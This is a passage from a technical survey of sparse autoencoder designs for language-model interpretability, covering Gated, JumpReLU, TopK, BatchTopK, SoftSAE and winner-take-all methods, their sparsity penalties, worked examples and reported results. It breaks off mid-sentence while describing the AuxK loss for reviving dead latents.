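| L1 | 196,608 | 27.8 | 3.028 | 97.2% | 0.88 |
| Gated | 131,072 | 28.0 | 2.793 | 98.5% | 1.00 |
| Gated | 131,072 | 12.3 | 3.029 | 97.1% | 1.00 |

With about 28 active latents, the Gated SAE added 0.25 to the loss and the L1 SAE added 0.49. This difference looks small in the percentages because their baseline is the loss with all activations set to zero, which is 19.6. The Gated SAE needed fewer than half as many active latents to match the L1 SAE's loss. The last column measures shrinkage. A value of 0.88 means that dividing the reconstructions by 0.88 would give the best fit. In a sparser L1 SAE, with 10.4 active latents, the value was 0.77.

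The advantage looks larger at layer 27, but it is weaker evidence about the penalty because the comparison is partly with failed training runs. Fewer than 4% of the latents in the L1 SAEs were alive at that layer, compared with about 30% in the Gated SAEs.

Correcting shrinkage explains only a small part of the improvement. Rajamanoharan and colleagues took trained L1 SAEs for the one-layer model, froze their encoder and decoder directions, and learned a new scale and offset for each latent's value. This removed the shrinkage but left most of the gap between L1 and Gated SAEs, so they concluded that Gated SAEs learn better directions. The evidence for better decoder directions is weaker. When they replaced both encoders with an iterative search for the best sparse code, the best Gated dictionary was only marginally better than the best L1 dictionary. They also noted that removing the many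 weakly active latents from L1 SAEs might close some of the gap.

Raters who did not know which SAE a latent came from scored 342 latents as interpretable (2), maybe interpretable (1) or uninterpretable (0). Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average (90% confidence interval 0 to 0.26). This is too uncertain to conclude that they are more interpretable, but there is no sign that better reconstruction made them less so.

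### JumpReLU and the gradient of a threshold

Three months later, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, dropped the second path and trained the threshold directly. If u is the encoder's output for a latent before the activation function, then JumpReLU gives

z = u if u > θ, and z = 0 otherwise

Each latent has its own positive threshold θ. The loss is the squared error plus an L0 penalty:

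‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

This penalty avoids both shrinkage and the scale loophole, but θ is hard to learn. Unless some u lies almost exactly at the threshold, a tiny change in θ leaves the same latents active with the same values, so the gradient with respect to θ is zero.

The loss averaged over all possible inputs does change smoothly, because raising θ slightly always turns the latent off for a small fraction of them. Each of those inputs saves λ but loses whatever the latent contributed to the reconstruction. Let B be the reduction in squared error from including the latent at the value θ, and p(θ) the probability density of u at the threshold. Then the derivative of the expected loss with respect to θ is

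p(θ) × (average of B − λ)

where the average is over inputs for which u equals θ. If the latent reduces the error by less than λ on these borderline inputs, the derivative is negative and gradient descent raises the threshold. If it reduces the error by more, the threshold falls.

With a one-dimensional input, a decoder weight of 1 and u = x, turning the latent on at u = θ reduces the squared error from θ² to 0, so B is θ². Suppose λ = 0.4. At a threshold of 0.5, B − λ is 0.25 − 0.4 = −0.15, so the threshold rises. At 0.8, it is 0.64 − 0.4 = 0.24, so the threshold falls. The threshold settles at √0.4, about 0.63, the cut-off that minimises the L0-penalised loss for a single latent.

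A finite batch rarely contains an input with u exactly at θ, so the method uses inputs within a narrow window of width ε around θ. This requires a straight-through estimator, which keeps the true step function when computing the output but substitutes a different derivative when computing gradients. For the L0 term, the substitute derivative with respect to θ is −1/ε inside the window and zero outside. For the latent's value, it is −θ/ε inside the window. The batch gradient is then the average over the whole batch of (B − λ)/ε for inputs in the window and zero for the rest. The researchers showed that this is a standard statistical estimate of the derivative above. The estimate is noisy if the window is too narrow, because few inputs fall inside it, and biased if the window is too wide, because it includes inputs far from the threshold. They used ε = 0.001, after scaling the activations to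 an average squared length of 1.

Only the thresholds receive a gradient from the sparsity penalty. The reconstruction loss alone trains the encoder and decoder weights, as in an SAE that keeps the k largest activations.

For the 2024 comparison, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on eight billion tokens from Gemma 2 9B, at three depths and three kinds of site. At the same average L0, the JumpReLU SAEs consistently raised the language model's loss less than the Gated ones, and they matched or slightly outperformed TopK SAEs, which keep the k largest activations. The researchers called the method "a mild improvement". JumpReLU SAEs also take less compute to train than either alternative, because they need neither the Gated SAE's extra reconstruction nor TopK's partial sort of the latents.

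JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more latents that were active on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did, and such latents tend to be harder to interpret. These latents never made up more than 0.06% of the dictionary, or about 79 latents. Five people rated 405 latents and found those from the three designs similarly interpretable. A language model that predicted activations from written explanations did slightly better on JumpReLU latents than on Gated ones, but the scores varied far more within each design than between them. Even latents from an untrained SAE scored above zero, so a modest positive score is weak evidence that an explanation is right.

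### Penalties between L1 and L0

Another way to approach L0 is to change the shape of the penalty during training. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*, proposed p-annealing, which replaces the L1 penalty with

λ Σ |zᵢ|^p

and lowers p gradually from 1. At p = 1 this is L1. As p approaches 0, each non-zero latent costs close to λ whatever its size, as under L0.

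In the single-latent example, shrinkage declines as the input grows. With λ = 0.4 and p = 0.5, an input of 1.0 gives a latent of about 0.89, compared with 0.8 under L1 and 1.0 under L0. An input of 10 gives 9.97. The penalty is steeper than L1 for small values, so an input of 0.3 gives zero instead of 0.1.

For p below 1 the penalty is not convex, so gradient descent can stop at a solution that is not the best. For example, an input of 0.45 gives a latent of 0.25 under L1. When p drops to 0.5, that value is still a local minimum, with a loss of 0.24, but setting the latent to zero would give a lower loss of 0.20. Gradient descent from the L1 solution therefore leaves the latent active. Starting with L1 makes the penalty convex at first, but it does not guarantee that training ends with the best set of active latents under the final penalty.

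### Latents that can be negative

In Olshausen and Field's sparse coding, a latent could be positive or negative. The ReLU, Gated and JumpReLU designs allow only positive values, so they need two latents to represent opposite amounts of one direction. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction by using a gate with a threshold on each side of zero. The latent is zero between the thresholds, and outside them it takes a positive or negative value along the same decoder column. The sparsity penalty grows with the gate's distance outside the thresholds, and an auxiliary reconstruction trains the gate as in the original Gated SAE. Without the auxiliary term, 98% of the latents died.

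If a fraction q of the features come in exactly opposite pairs, signed latents reduce the number of latents needed to 1 − q/2 times the original number. The extra thresholds and scales add few parameters, so with 2,048-dimensional activations the design saves parameters once q exceeds about 0.3%.

Wieciech and colleagues compared signed SAEs with 16,384 latents to Gated SAEs with 32,768, at three sites in each of two language models, Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. With 64 active latents, the signed SAEs' fraction of variance explained differed from that of the Gated SAEs by −0.008 to +0.022, and their share of dead latents was 35 to 82 percentage points lower. Compared with Gated SAEs of the *same* size, the signed SAEs explained more variance at the MLP outputs (by 0.017 and 0.013), slightly less at the attention outputs, and about the same in the residual stream.

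These results do not show that signed codes need half as many working latents. In one comparison on Pythia-1B, 73% of the larger Gated SAE's latents were dead, so it had about 8,800 in use, while the signed SAE had about 16,300 in use. Training also reset the thresholds of dead latents in the smaller signed SAEs, which may explain part of the difference in dead latents.

The two sides of a signed latent usually don't have opposite meanings. In a blinded audit, a judge could rarely name opposite meanings, either for the two sides of a signed latent or for pairs of Gated latents that pointed in nearly opposite directions. Changing one signed latent did move the language model's behaviour both ways, which supports the idea of a shared direction, while a pair of supposedly opposite non-negative latents did not have this effect. Allowing negative values therefore seems to use the dictionary's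 capacity better without making the latents easier to name.

### What open releases use

Training SAEs for every layer of a language model takes a lot of compute, so several groups have released collections for others to use. Gemma Scope (Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), a collection for the Gemma 2 models, relies mainly on JumpReLU. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), He, Wang and colleagues also chose JumpReLU for Qwen3-Instruct SAE, Alibaba's collection for the Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They cited its slight advantage over Gated and TopK SAEs in earlier comparisons, its performance in Gemma Scope, and the way it lets the number of active latents vary from token to token.

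Instead of adjusting λ to obtain a suitable sparsity, they fixed it at 1 and set a target L0, with values of 80 and 160 for Qwen3-1.7B. The JumpReLU paper had introduced such a target with the penalty

λ(‖z‖₀ / L0_target − 1)²

This makes the sparsity of the trained SAE predictable, but as written it also discourages variation in the number of active latents between inputs. With a target of 80, an input with 40 active latents and one with 120 each receive a penalty of 0.25λ, even though they average 80. The plain L0 penalty would give these two inputs the same total as two inputs with 80 active latents each.

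In He and colleagues' tests, averaged over layers, the higher target made little difference to the fraction of variance explained but generally reduced the damage to the language model's predictions. The squared error weights all directions in the activations equally, but the model's predictions can depend strongly on directions that account for little of the variance.

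## Keeping only the k largest activations

A penalty controls sparsity indirectly. Researchers choose its weight λ, train the SAE, count the active latents, and retrain with a different λ if the count is wrong. A k-sparse autoencoder needs no penalty because it keeps only the k largest latents, and researchers set k directly. In Makhzani and Frey's original version, this selection is also the network's only non-linearity.

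### The algorithm

The encoder and decoder use the same matrix D, an arrangement called tied weights. Column dⱼ therefore both detects latent j and rebuilds its contribution. With a for the encoder's biases and b for the decoder's, training handles each input x as follows:

1. Compute every latent, z = Dᵀx + a.
2. Find the set Γ of the k largest latents and set all the others to zero.
3. Compute the reconstruction x̂ = Dz + b and the squared error ‖x − x̂‖².
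4. Adjust the weights by gradient descent, treating Γ as fixed.

If r = x̂ − x is the remaining error, the gradient for the column of a selected latent is

2zⱼr + 2(dⱼᵀr)x

The first term comes from the column's role in the decoder and the second from its role in the encoder. For a latent outside Γ, the gradient is zero. The choice of Γ adds nothing to the gradient, because a small enough change in the weights doesn't change which k latents are largest. JumpReLU needs a substitute derivative here because it learns its thresholds, whereas k is fixed in advance. But a latent that never reaches the top k is never trained, so for small k Makhzani and Frey began training with a larger value and lowered it gradually.

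When the codes were later used for classification, the encoder kept the αk largest latents instead of the k largest, with α chosen on validation data. The best α was 3 for one dataset and 2 for another. Keeping the extra latents helped only slightly.

### One step of a sparse coding algorithm

Makhzani and Frey derived this procedure from iterative thresholding with inversion, which finds a sparse code for x when the dictionary is already known. It starts from z = 0 and alternates between two steps:

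- **Support estimation:** compute z + Dᵀ(x − Dz), and let Γ be the positions of its k largest entries.
- **Inversion:** set the latents outside Γ to zero, and choose the others by least squares, z_Γ = (D_ΓᵀD_Γ)⁻¹D_Γᵀx, where D_Γ contains only the columns in Γ.

In the first round z is zero, so the algorithm selects the k largest entries of Dᵀx. Apart from the bias, this is what the autoencoder's encoder does. If z is now the true code and the columns have unit length, then

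Dᵀx = z + (DᵀD − I)z

The second term is the interference between overlapping columns. If the columns are perpendicular, this term is zero and one round is enough. Otherwise, later rounds subtract the current code's reconstruction from the input and estimate the support again.

The k-sparse autoencoder stops after the first support estimate and replaces the inversion with a gradient step that changes the latents' values and the dictionary together. The encoder's term in the gradient partly serves the inversion's purpose, because it pushes the encoder towards values that reduce the error r. At the least-squares solution, r is perpendicular to every selected column dⱼ, so dⱼᵀr is zero and the term disappears.

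The approximation can be rough for a single input. Suppose two unit columns have an inner product of 0.5 and both latents should be 1. The encoder gives 1.5 for each, while inversion gives 1. Training can reduce such errors only through the weights, which all inputs share.

### When one step finds the right latents

The coherence μ of a dictionary is the largest absolute inner product between two different unit-length columns. Makhzani and Frey proved that low coherence makes a single support estimate sufficient. Suppose x = Dz exactly, with k positive latents, the largest of size z₁ and the smallest of size z_k. If

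kμ ≤ z_k / (2z₁)

then the k largest entries of Dᵀx belong to the k active latents.

The proof bounds the entry for each latent i, yᵢ = zᵢ + Σ⟨dᵢ, dⱼ⟩zⱼ, where the sum runs over the other active latents. Each term of the sum lies between −μz₁ and μz₁. An active latent has k − 1 such terms, so its entry is at least z_k − (k − 1)μz₁. An inactive latent has zᵢ = 0 and k such terms, so its entry is at most kμz₁. Every active latent therefore has a larger entry than every inactive one if (2k − 1)μz₁ < z_k, which follows from the theorem's condition whenever μ is positive.

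The theorem assumes that a true sparse code exists, but it may not be the only one. Makhzani and Frey state that the sparsest code is unique if k ≤ 1 + 1/μ, and cite Donoho and Elad (2003), *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*. The formula appears to lack a factor of one half. Donoho and Elad's later review with a third author, Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, gives the condition as

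k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

Tropp (2004), in *Greed is Good*, has the same expression in a theorem on two standard algorithms for finding sparse codes.

The half arises because uniqueness involves two codes. If two different codes with at most k non-zero latents give the same x, their difference has at most 2k non-zero entries, and D maps it to zero. Some set of p columns, with p at most 2k, is therefore linearly dependent. The column with the largest coefficient in that dependence must be cancelled by the other p − 1, but each overlaps with it by at most μ, so (p − 1)μ must be at least 1. Two such codes can therefore exist only if 2k ≥ 1 + 1/μ.

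The three vectors at 120 degrees are a counterexample to the condition without the factor of one half. Their coherence μ is 1/2, so 1 + 1/μ is 3 and that condition allows k = 2. But if latents may be negative, the codes (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, −1) produce the same point. Both have two non-zero latents, and no code for that point has fewer. The corrected condition requires k < 1.5, so it covers only codes with one active latent.

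### The guarantee at modern scale

The residual stream of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, has 768 dimensions. Consider an SAE on it with 32,768 latents. With d dimensions and m latents, the Welch bound says that coherence is at least

√((m − d) / (d(m − 1)))

which is about 0.036 here. Even with the best possible dictionary, the theorem therefore covers at most 14 equal latents. If the smallest active latent is half the size of the largest, it covers 7, and if it is a tenth, only one. SAEs on this model often use 32 active latents or more.

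Repeating the support estimate removes the dependence on the latents' relative sizes. Maleki (2009), in *Coherence Analysis of Iterative Thresholding Algorithms*, studied the same scheme without the inversion step and proved that it finds the right latents if k < 1/(3.1μ). At a coherence of 0.036, this allows 9 latents. Unequal latents only require more rounds, because the algorithm finds the large ones first and then subtracts their interference from the small ones.

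These bounds cover the worst case, in which every overlap is as large as the largest one and all the interference adds up in the most harmful direction. They are very pessimistic for random directions. Two random unit vectors in 768 dimensions typically have an inner product of about 0.036 in absolute value, but the largest among the 537 million pairs in a dictionary of 32,768 is about 0.21. With that maximum, the theorem guarantees recovery of only two equally active latents.

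In practice, positive and negative overlaps partly cancel, so typical interference grows with √k rather than k. With 14 active latents of size 1, the typical interference is about 0.13. The strongest inactive entry should be about 0.54 and the weakest active one about 0.78, so the encoder usually finds all 14. With 32 active latents, the strongest inactive entry is about 0.8 and the weakest active one about 0.6, so some errors are likely. By the same estimate, about 28 of the 32 selected latents would still be correct, even though exact recovery is no longer guaranteed.

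The problem can be harder with a trained dictionary than with a random one. Related features may have similar directions and occur together, in which case their interference does not cancel.

A code can also be unique with many more non-zero latents than the coherence bound guarantees. As Bruckstein and colleagues explain, any d columns of a random d-dimensional Gaussian dictionary are almost certainly linearly independent, so every code with at most d/2 non-zero latents is the unique sparsest one. For 768 dimensions the limit is 384 latents, though a unique code can still be very hard to find.

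Makhzani and Frey also argued the converse, that the learned dictionary must be sufficiently incoherent because the encoder finds the support once the reconstruction error approaches zero. This does not follow, because low coherence is sufficient for recovery but not necessary. A low error also does not prove that the support is correct, as the example of the colours showed.

### Digits and toys

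To test the codes, Makhzani and Frey trained autoencoders without labels, froze them, and trained a linear classifier on the latents. The autoencoders had 1,000 latents for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 4,000 for NORB, a set of photographs of 50 toys in five categories. The alternatives included a denoising autoencoder, which learns to rebuild a clean image from one with a fifth of its pixels removed, and a dropout autoencoder, which trains with a random half of its latents switched off.

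| Features | Error on MNIST | Error on NORB |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 7.20% | 23% |
| Restricted Boltzmann machine | 1.81% | 10.6% |
| Dropout autoencoder | 1.80% | 10.1% |
| Denoising autoencoder | 1.95% | 9.5% |
| k-sparse, low k | 2.10% (k = 10) | 9.5% (k = 75) |
| k-sparse, medium k | 1.35% (k = 25) | 8.6% (k = 150) |
| k-sparse, high k | 1.54% (k = 40) | 10.4% (k = 200) |

The k-sparse autoencoder had the lowest error on both datasets, but only with a suitable k. With k = 10, it did worse on MNIST than every alternative except raw pixels. With a better k, its lead on MNIST was still small in absolute terms. It misclassified 25 fewer of the 10,000 test images than an autoencoder that combined dropout and denoising, which had an error of 1.60%.

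The advantage shrank when Makhzani and Frey used the autoencoders only to initialise a classifier and then trained all its weights with labels. On MNIST, the k-sparse version had an error rate of 1.08% with one layer and 0.97% with two, compared with 1.05% and 0.85% for the dropout version. On NORB, the k-sparse version's error rate was lower with one layer (7.8% against 8.2%) but higher with two (7.4% against 7.0%).

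The value of k affects what each latent represents, which explains why a medium k worked best for a linear classifier. With k = 100 on MNIST, the learned columns were small local marks, too primitive for such a classifier to combine. With k = 40, each latent had to account for more of the image, and the columns became longer strokes. With k = 10, they resembled whole digits and no longer divided the image into parts. On patches of natural images, with 1,000 latents and k = 50, the columns were localised Gabor patterns like those Olshausen and Field had found with a penalty.

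### TopK SAEs for language models

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, brought the rule to language models as the TopK SAE. Their encoder has its own weights, which start as the transpose of the decoder's and can then diverge:

z = TopK(W(x − b))

The loss is the squared error plus a small term to keep latents from dying. With 32,768 latents, TopK gave a lower reconstruction error than ReLU SAEs at the same number of active latents, and about the same error as Gated SAEs. Its advantage over ReLU grew with dictionary size. When Gao and colleagues put the reconstructions into the language model, TopK increased the model's prediction loss the least of all the activation functions they tried.

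They tested for shrinkage by bringing back the inversion step. For each input, they kept the trained SAE's decoder and its choice of active latents, and searched for the non-negative values that gave the best reconstruction. In ReLU SAEs, the best values were larger on average than the encoder's, as expected from L1. In TopK SAEs, the corrections were smaller and had no consistent direction. The new values reduced the error for both designs but closed only part of the gap between them, so avoiding shrinkage explains only part of TopK's advantage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about Gated SAEs.

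A fixed k also makes it easier to study scale, because SAEs of different sizes have exactly the same sparsity. For SAEs on GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted the error, as a fraction of the error from always predicting the average activation, with

exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln m − 0.042 ln k ln m) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

where m is the number of latents. At k = 32, the formula gives 0.42 for 131,072 latents and 0.30 for 16.8 million. The second term, which does not depend on m, accounts for 0.20 of both figures. At k = 128, the error falls from 0.34 to 0.23, and the second term is 0.18. More latents thus help more when k is larger, but the fit implies that no dictionary, however large, would remove the rest of the error at these values of k. Gao and colleagues suggested that it may come from unstructured noise or from kinds of structure that sparse sums cannot express. The formula holds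 only while k is small compared with the number of input dimensions.

The largest SAE in "Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens. When its reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The SAE looks much better on the usual metric, where it scored 98.2%, because that metric measures how much of the loss increase from zeroing the activations the reconstructions avoid.

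Lower error does not always mean better latents. Gao and colleagues pointed out that with k = 1 and an unlimited dictionary, an autoencoder could assign a separate latent to every possible input and reconstruct perfectly without finding any structure. They therefore also tested the latents on GPT-2 Small, and the best k depended on the test. Simple explanations based on text patterns fitted the latents better when k was small. Single latents predicted 61 known properties, such as sentiment or language, best when k was intermediate. Removing a latent affected fewer of the model's predictions as k grew, until it approached the model's 768 dimensions.

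### Changing k after training

A TopK SAE ranks its latents, so k can be changed after training. Gao and colleagues found that as k increases, the reconstruction error falls until k is slightly above its training value, then rises substantially. A latent below the top k on a given input receives no gradient from that input, so training never gives it a useful value there, and adding many such latents damages the reconstruction. This damage did not matter for Makhzani and Frey's wider selection, because their classifier only needed informative latents.

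Multi-TopK reduces the problem by training on several values at once. If L(k) is the squared error with k active latents, then the loss

L(k) + L(4k)/8

was enough to make the error fall steadily as the number of latents increased. The cost was a slightly higher error at k itself. HierarchicalTopK, which *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) describes alongside TopK, also trains one SAE for several levels of sparsity.

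An autoencoder trained with Multi-TopK can also switch from a fixed number of latents to a fixed threshold after training, with almost no loss in reconstruction quality at the same average sparsity. Some tokens then use more latents than others. Gao and colleagues thought requiring exactly k latents for every token was probably suboptimal, and would have preferred to fix only the average.

### BatchTopK

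Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, selected latents across a whole training batch. For a batch of n inputs, BatchTopK keeps the nk largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so the number kept can vary between inputs.

Suppose a batch has two inputs, k is 2, and the columns are perpendicular. The encoder gives (5, 0.4, 0.3) for the first input and (4, 3, 2) for the second. TopK keeps two latents for each input and discards 0.3 and 2, for a total squared error of 0.09 + 4 = 4.09. BatchTopK keeps 5, 4, 3 and 2, for a total of 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25. An L0 penalty with one λ for all inputs would make the same choice as BatchTopK, since it also applies a single cut-off to every latent.

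With BatchTopK, the code for an input depends on the other texts in its batch. To avoid this after training, Bussmann and colleagues instead apply a fixed threshold θ, the average over many batches of the smallest activation that BatchTopK kept. The result works like a JumpReLU SAE in which all latents share one threshold. This form has become common. For example, all the SAEs in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) use BatchTopK during training and a threshold afterwards.

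Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B on a billion tokens, with k set to 16, 32 or 64. BatchTopK generally had a lower reconstruction error than TopK and did less damage to the language model's predictions. It also did better than JumpReLU on both measures for GPT-2 Small. For Gemma, it had a lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU at every k, but did less damage to predictions only at k = 16. The researchers did not test whether people could interpret BatchTopK's latents, but expected them to be similar to TopK's.

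In the SAE examined, the number of active latents per input ranged from one to more than 80. Most of the inputs with the fewest active latents were the marker that opens each text, which carries little information. TopK would have activated k latents for each of these inputs.

The threshold also means that k only approximates the number of active latents after training. *SoftSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) reports that BatchTopK SAEs with a target of 140 averaged 152.8 active latents on embeddings from the image model CLIP. On Gemma 2 2B, a target of 160 gave 150.6.

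### Letting each input set its own k

Stępień and colleagues object that BatchTopK varies the number of latents for the wrong reason. Several high activations can be redundant, so an input with many of them does not necessarily need many latents. Their design, SoftSAE, predicts a separate number for each input with a small additional network:

k̂ = k_max × sigmoid(MLP(x))

The sigmoid lies between 0 and 1, and k_max is twice the target average. An ordinary top-k selection would give this network no gradient, so during most of training SoftSAE multiplies each latent by a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights summing to k̂. A small increase in k̂ then slightly changes the reconstruction, which gives the network a gradient.

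Soft weights make the limit inexact, because the SAE can store information in latents with tiny but non-zero weights, which barely count towards k̂. In the last phase of training, Stępień and colleagues therefore freeze the additional network and switch to selecting exactly k̂ latents, with k̂ rounded to a whole number.

The loss includes a penalty on the average of k̂ over inputs:

(1/β) ln(1 + exp(β(average k̂ − k)))

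The penalty is close to zero when the average is well below the target k and grows in proportion to the excess when the average is above k. It depends only on the average, so unlike the target penalty for the Qwen3 SAEs, it does not discourage variation between inputs.

As one would expect, the predicted number k̂ was low for pictures of a single bird against a plain background and high for pictures with text or several objects. Blurring a complicated picture or filling in parts of it lowered k̂ more reliably than covering parts with black rectangles, apparently because the rectangles' sharp edges counted as content.

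Choosing k for each input did not improve SoftSAE's reconstruction over BatchTopK's. On Gemma 2 2B, with a target of 160 active latents, SoftSAE explained 89.1% of the variance with an average of 152.7, while BatchTopK explained 90.4% with 150.6. On CLIP, with a target of 140, SoftSAE explained 93.5% with 149.3, and BatchTopK explained 94.3% with 152.8. BatchTopK's 3.5 extra latents on CLIP are too few to account for the difference.

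Absorption occurs when a general latent fails to fire on inputs that a more specific latent already covers. On Gemma with a target of 80, SoftSAE had an absorption score of 0.093, compared with 0.116 for BatchTopK and 0.159 for TopK (lower is better). With a target of 20, TopK did better than SoftSAE, scoring 0.255 against 0.299. Training SoftSAE on Gemma took about 6 hours instead of 2.5, and the soft selection becomes a bottleneck for large dictionaries.

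Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention*, remove the target altogether. Their SAE borrows the attention mechanism of transformers. It compares the input with every dictionary vector to obtain a list of scores s, and turns the scores into latents with a function called sparsemax:

zᵢ = max(sᵢ − τ, 0), with τ chosen so that the latents sum to 1

The gaps between the scores determine how many latents are active. For scores of 2, 1.5 and 0.2, τ is 1.25 and the latents are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. If the top score rises to 3, τ becomes 2 and only the first latent is active, with a value of 1.

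The scale of the scores controls sparsity, so there is no k or λ to choose. Doubling the first list to 4, 3 and 0.4 leaves only one active latent. Training sets this scale through the reconstruction error alone, so the loss does not directly favour a sparser code. The constraint also turns the latents into proportions, which makes each reconstruction a weighted average of dictionary vectors rather than a sum with unrestricted weights.

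Wang and colleagues replaced activations inside CLIP with reconstructions that used only the ten latents most often active for each class of image. ImageNet accuracy was 22% with a ReLU SAE, 40% with an SAE that used sparsemax and an ordinary encoder, and 42% with the full design, so most of the improvement came from sparsemax.

The results on GPT-2 Small are harder to interpret. The TopK baselines used k = 32, while sparsemax had no fixed number of active latents, so the methods were not compared at equal sparsity. The reconstruction errors also varied erratically with dictionary size. For sparsemax they were 0.005, 0.038, 0.004 and 0.039 as the number of latents doubled three times, from 3,072 to 24,576, and TopK's errors rose and fell in the same pattern. A larger dictionary should not make reconstruction several times worse, so these figures probably reflect problems in training as well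 as differences between the methods.

On ImageNet, sparsemax used an average of 24 latents per input, and Wang and colleagues tried k = 24 in the older designs. On a dataset of food photographs, BatchTopK classified better with k = 24 than with k = 32 in every test. The same change improved TopK when the reconstructions used the top 5, 10 or 50 latents for each class, but lowered its accuracy from 8.6% to 1.0% when they used only the top latent and from 55% to 48% when they used all the latents.

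## Keeping every latent in use

A TopK SAE gives no gradient to the latents it leaves out, so a latent that no input activates tends to stay inactive. Such a latent, called dead, uses memory and computation but describes nothing. The problem gets worse as dictionaries grow. Gao and colleagues point out that only 12 million of the 34 million latents in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet were alive.

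Counts of dead latents depend on how long researchers wait for a latent to fire before calling it dead. Gao and colleagues waited 10 million tokens, while a later study of several kinds of model used 100,000 held-out inputs, so rates from different studies are only roughly comparable.

### How a few latents take over

A latent that narrowly misses being selected may never be selected later. Suppose k is 1, the encoder and decoder share their weights, and the inputs are (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.4). Latent A has the column (1, 0) and latent B has (0.6, 0.8). A's activations are 1 and 0.9, while B's are 0.6 and 0.86, so A is selected both times. Training then turns A's column towards (0.98, 0.20), the single direction that best fits the two inputs. On the second input, A's activation rises to 0.96 while B's stays at 0.86, so the gap between them grows from 0.04 to 0.10.

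Makhzani and Frey described this problem in 2013. With k = 15 on MNIST, their autoencoder first assigned individual latents to groups of training images, much as k-means clustering does. It then kept selecting and strengthening the same latents, and the others stopped learning. To prevent this, they started with k = 100, lowered it steadily to 15 over the first half of training, then held it there. With 1,000 latents, each image at first trains 10% of the dictionary instead of 1.5%. In the example above, starting with k = 2 would give B a gradient too, so the two columns could move apart.

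ReLU SAEs can lose latents without any competition. If the encoder's output for a latent is negative on every input, ReLU always returns zero and the latent's weights get no gradient. An L1 penalty makes this more likely because it pushes down every active latent.

### A quota for each latent

Two years later, in *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders*, Makhzani and Frey made each latent fire on a fixed share of each training batch. For every latent, the method keeps the largest few percent of its activations across the batch and sets the rest to zero. With a batch of 100 images and a share of 5%, each latent fires on five images. This rule imposes the desired average directly, so it doesn't need the weighted penalty that a KL target rate uses to discourage departures from that average. After training, Makhzani and Frey removed the limit and used the encoder's ordinary ReLU outputs.

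They considered it crucial that every latent learns from every batch. However, a ReLU latent can learn from a batch only if it is positive on at least one input, because otherwise the activations kept by the quota are all zero. The quota also does not limit how many latents can be active for one input.

A linear classifier trained on 2,000 of these latents, with a share of 5%, had an error of 1.20% on MNIST. The k-sparse autoencoder's error was 1.35%, but it had only 1,000 latents, so the rule may not explain the whole difference.

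A convolutional version applied each learned filter at every position in an image and kept only its strongest response. It could then apply the quota to those responses across the batch. With two stacked layers, the error on MNIST fell to 0.48%. With only 300 labelled images, the error was 3.47%, compared with 7.18% for a convolutional network trained on the labels alone. On photographs of house numbers, the stacked version was 93.1% accurate, compared with 90.6% for a method based on k-means and 97.5% for a fully supervised network. These tests show that the codes were useful for classification, but they don't measure how many latents the quota kept from going unused.

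*Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) applies the same constraint to language models. In a table of activations with one row per token and one column per latent, TopK keeps the k largest entries in each row, and BatchTopK keeps the largest entries anywhere in the table. A feature-choice SAE keeps the m largest entries in each column, which is the winner-take-all rule. Ayonrinde arrived at this rule by analogy with mixture-of-experts models, in which each specialised subnetwork can select the tokens it processes.

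The main difference is that Ayonrinde gave the latents unequal quotas. In SAEs that Gao and colleagues had released, the frequencies of the latents roughly followed Zipf's law, which also describes the frequencies of words. The quota for the latent of rank i was therefore proportional to

1 / (i + β)^α

with α close to 1 and β about 6.8 for SAEs on GPT-2 Small. The most common latent then fires about 14 times as often as the hundredth and 1,300 times as often as the ten-thousandth. These quotas beat equal ones by more than 10% on the share of the language model's loss recovered. Rare latents need large batches, however, or their quotas amount to less than one token per batch.

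Ayonrinde reported no dead latents in the feature-choice SAEs, but training also used two auxiliary losses to keep latents active. Training began without the quota, which was added in a final round of fine-tuning. Ayonrinde also lists a rate of 0% for SAEs with 16 million and 34 million latents, but the largest SAE in the experiments described has 24,576 latents, 32 times GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions, so the evidence for the method at very large scale is weak.

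### Bringing dead latents back

Bricken and colleagues restarted latents after they died, a procedure called resampling. They periodically looked for latents that had not fired for many training steps and reset their encoder weights to match inputs that the SAE reconstructed badly. This let a dictionary of a given size represent more features. Gao and colleagues resampled four times while training their ReLU baselines on GPT-2 Small, and those SAEs generally had no more dead latents than the TopK ones.

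Resampling was less effective in very large dictionaries. In the January 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Jermyn and Templeton reported that more than half of the latents could still die. They proposed ghost grads, an extra loss that trains dead latents to reproduce the SAE's remaining error. An exponential function replaces ReLU in this loss, so a latent gets a gradient even when the encoder's output for it is negative. Very few latents stayed dead, and often none did, but training took about twice as much computation. In the February issue, Conerly described ghost grads as a big improvement for one-layer models but found little difference in initial experiments on larger ones.

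AuxK, the version that Gao and colleagues developed, costs only about 10% more computation. Let e = x − x̂ be the error that remains after the SAE's normal reconstruction. AuxK takes the dead latents with the largest activations, typically 512 of them, and uses them alone to form an estimate ê of that error. The training loss becomes

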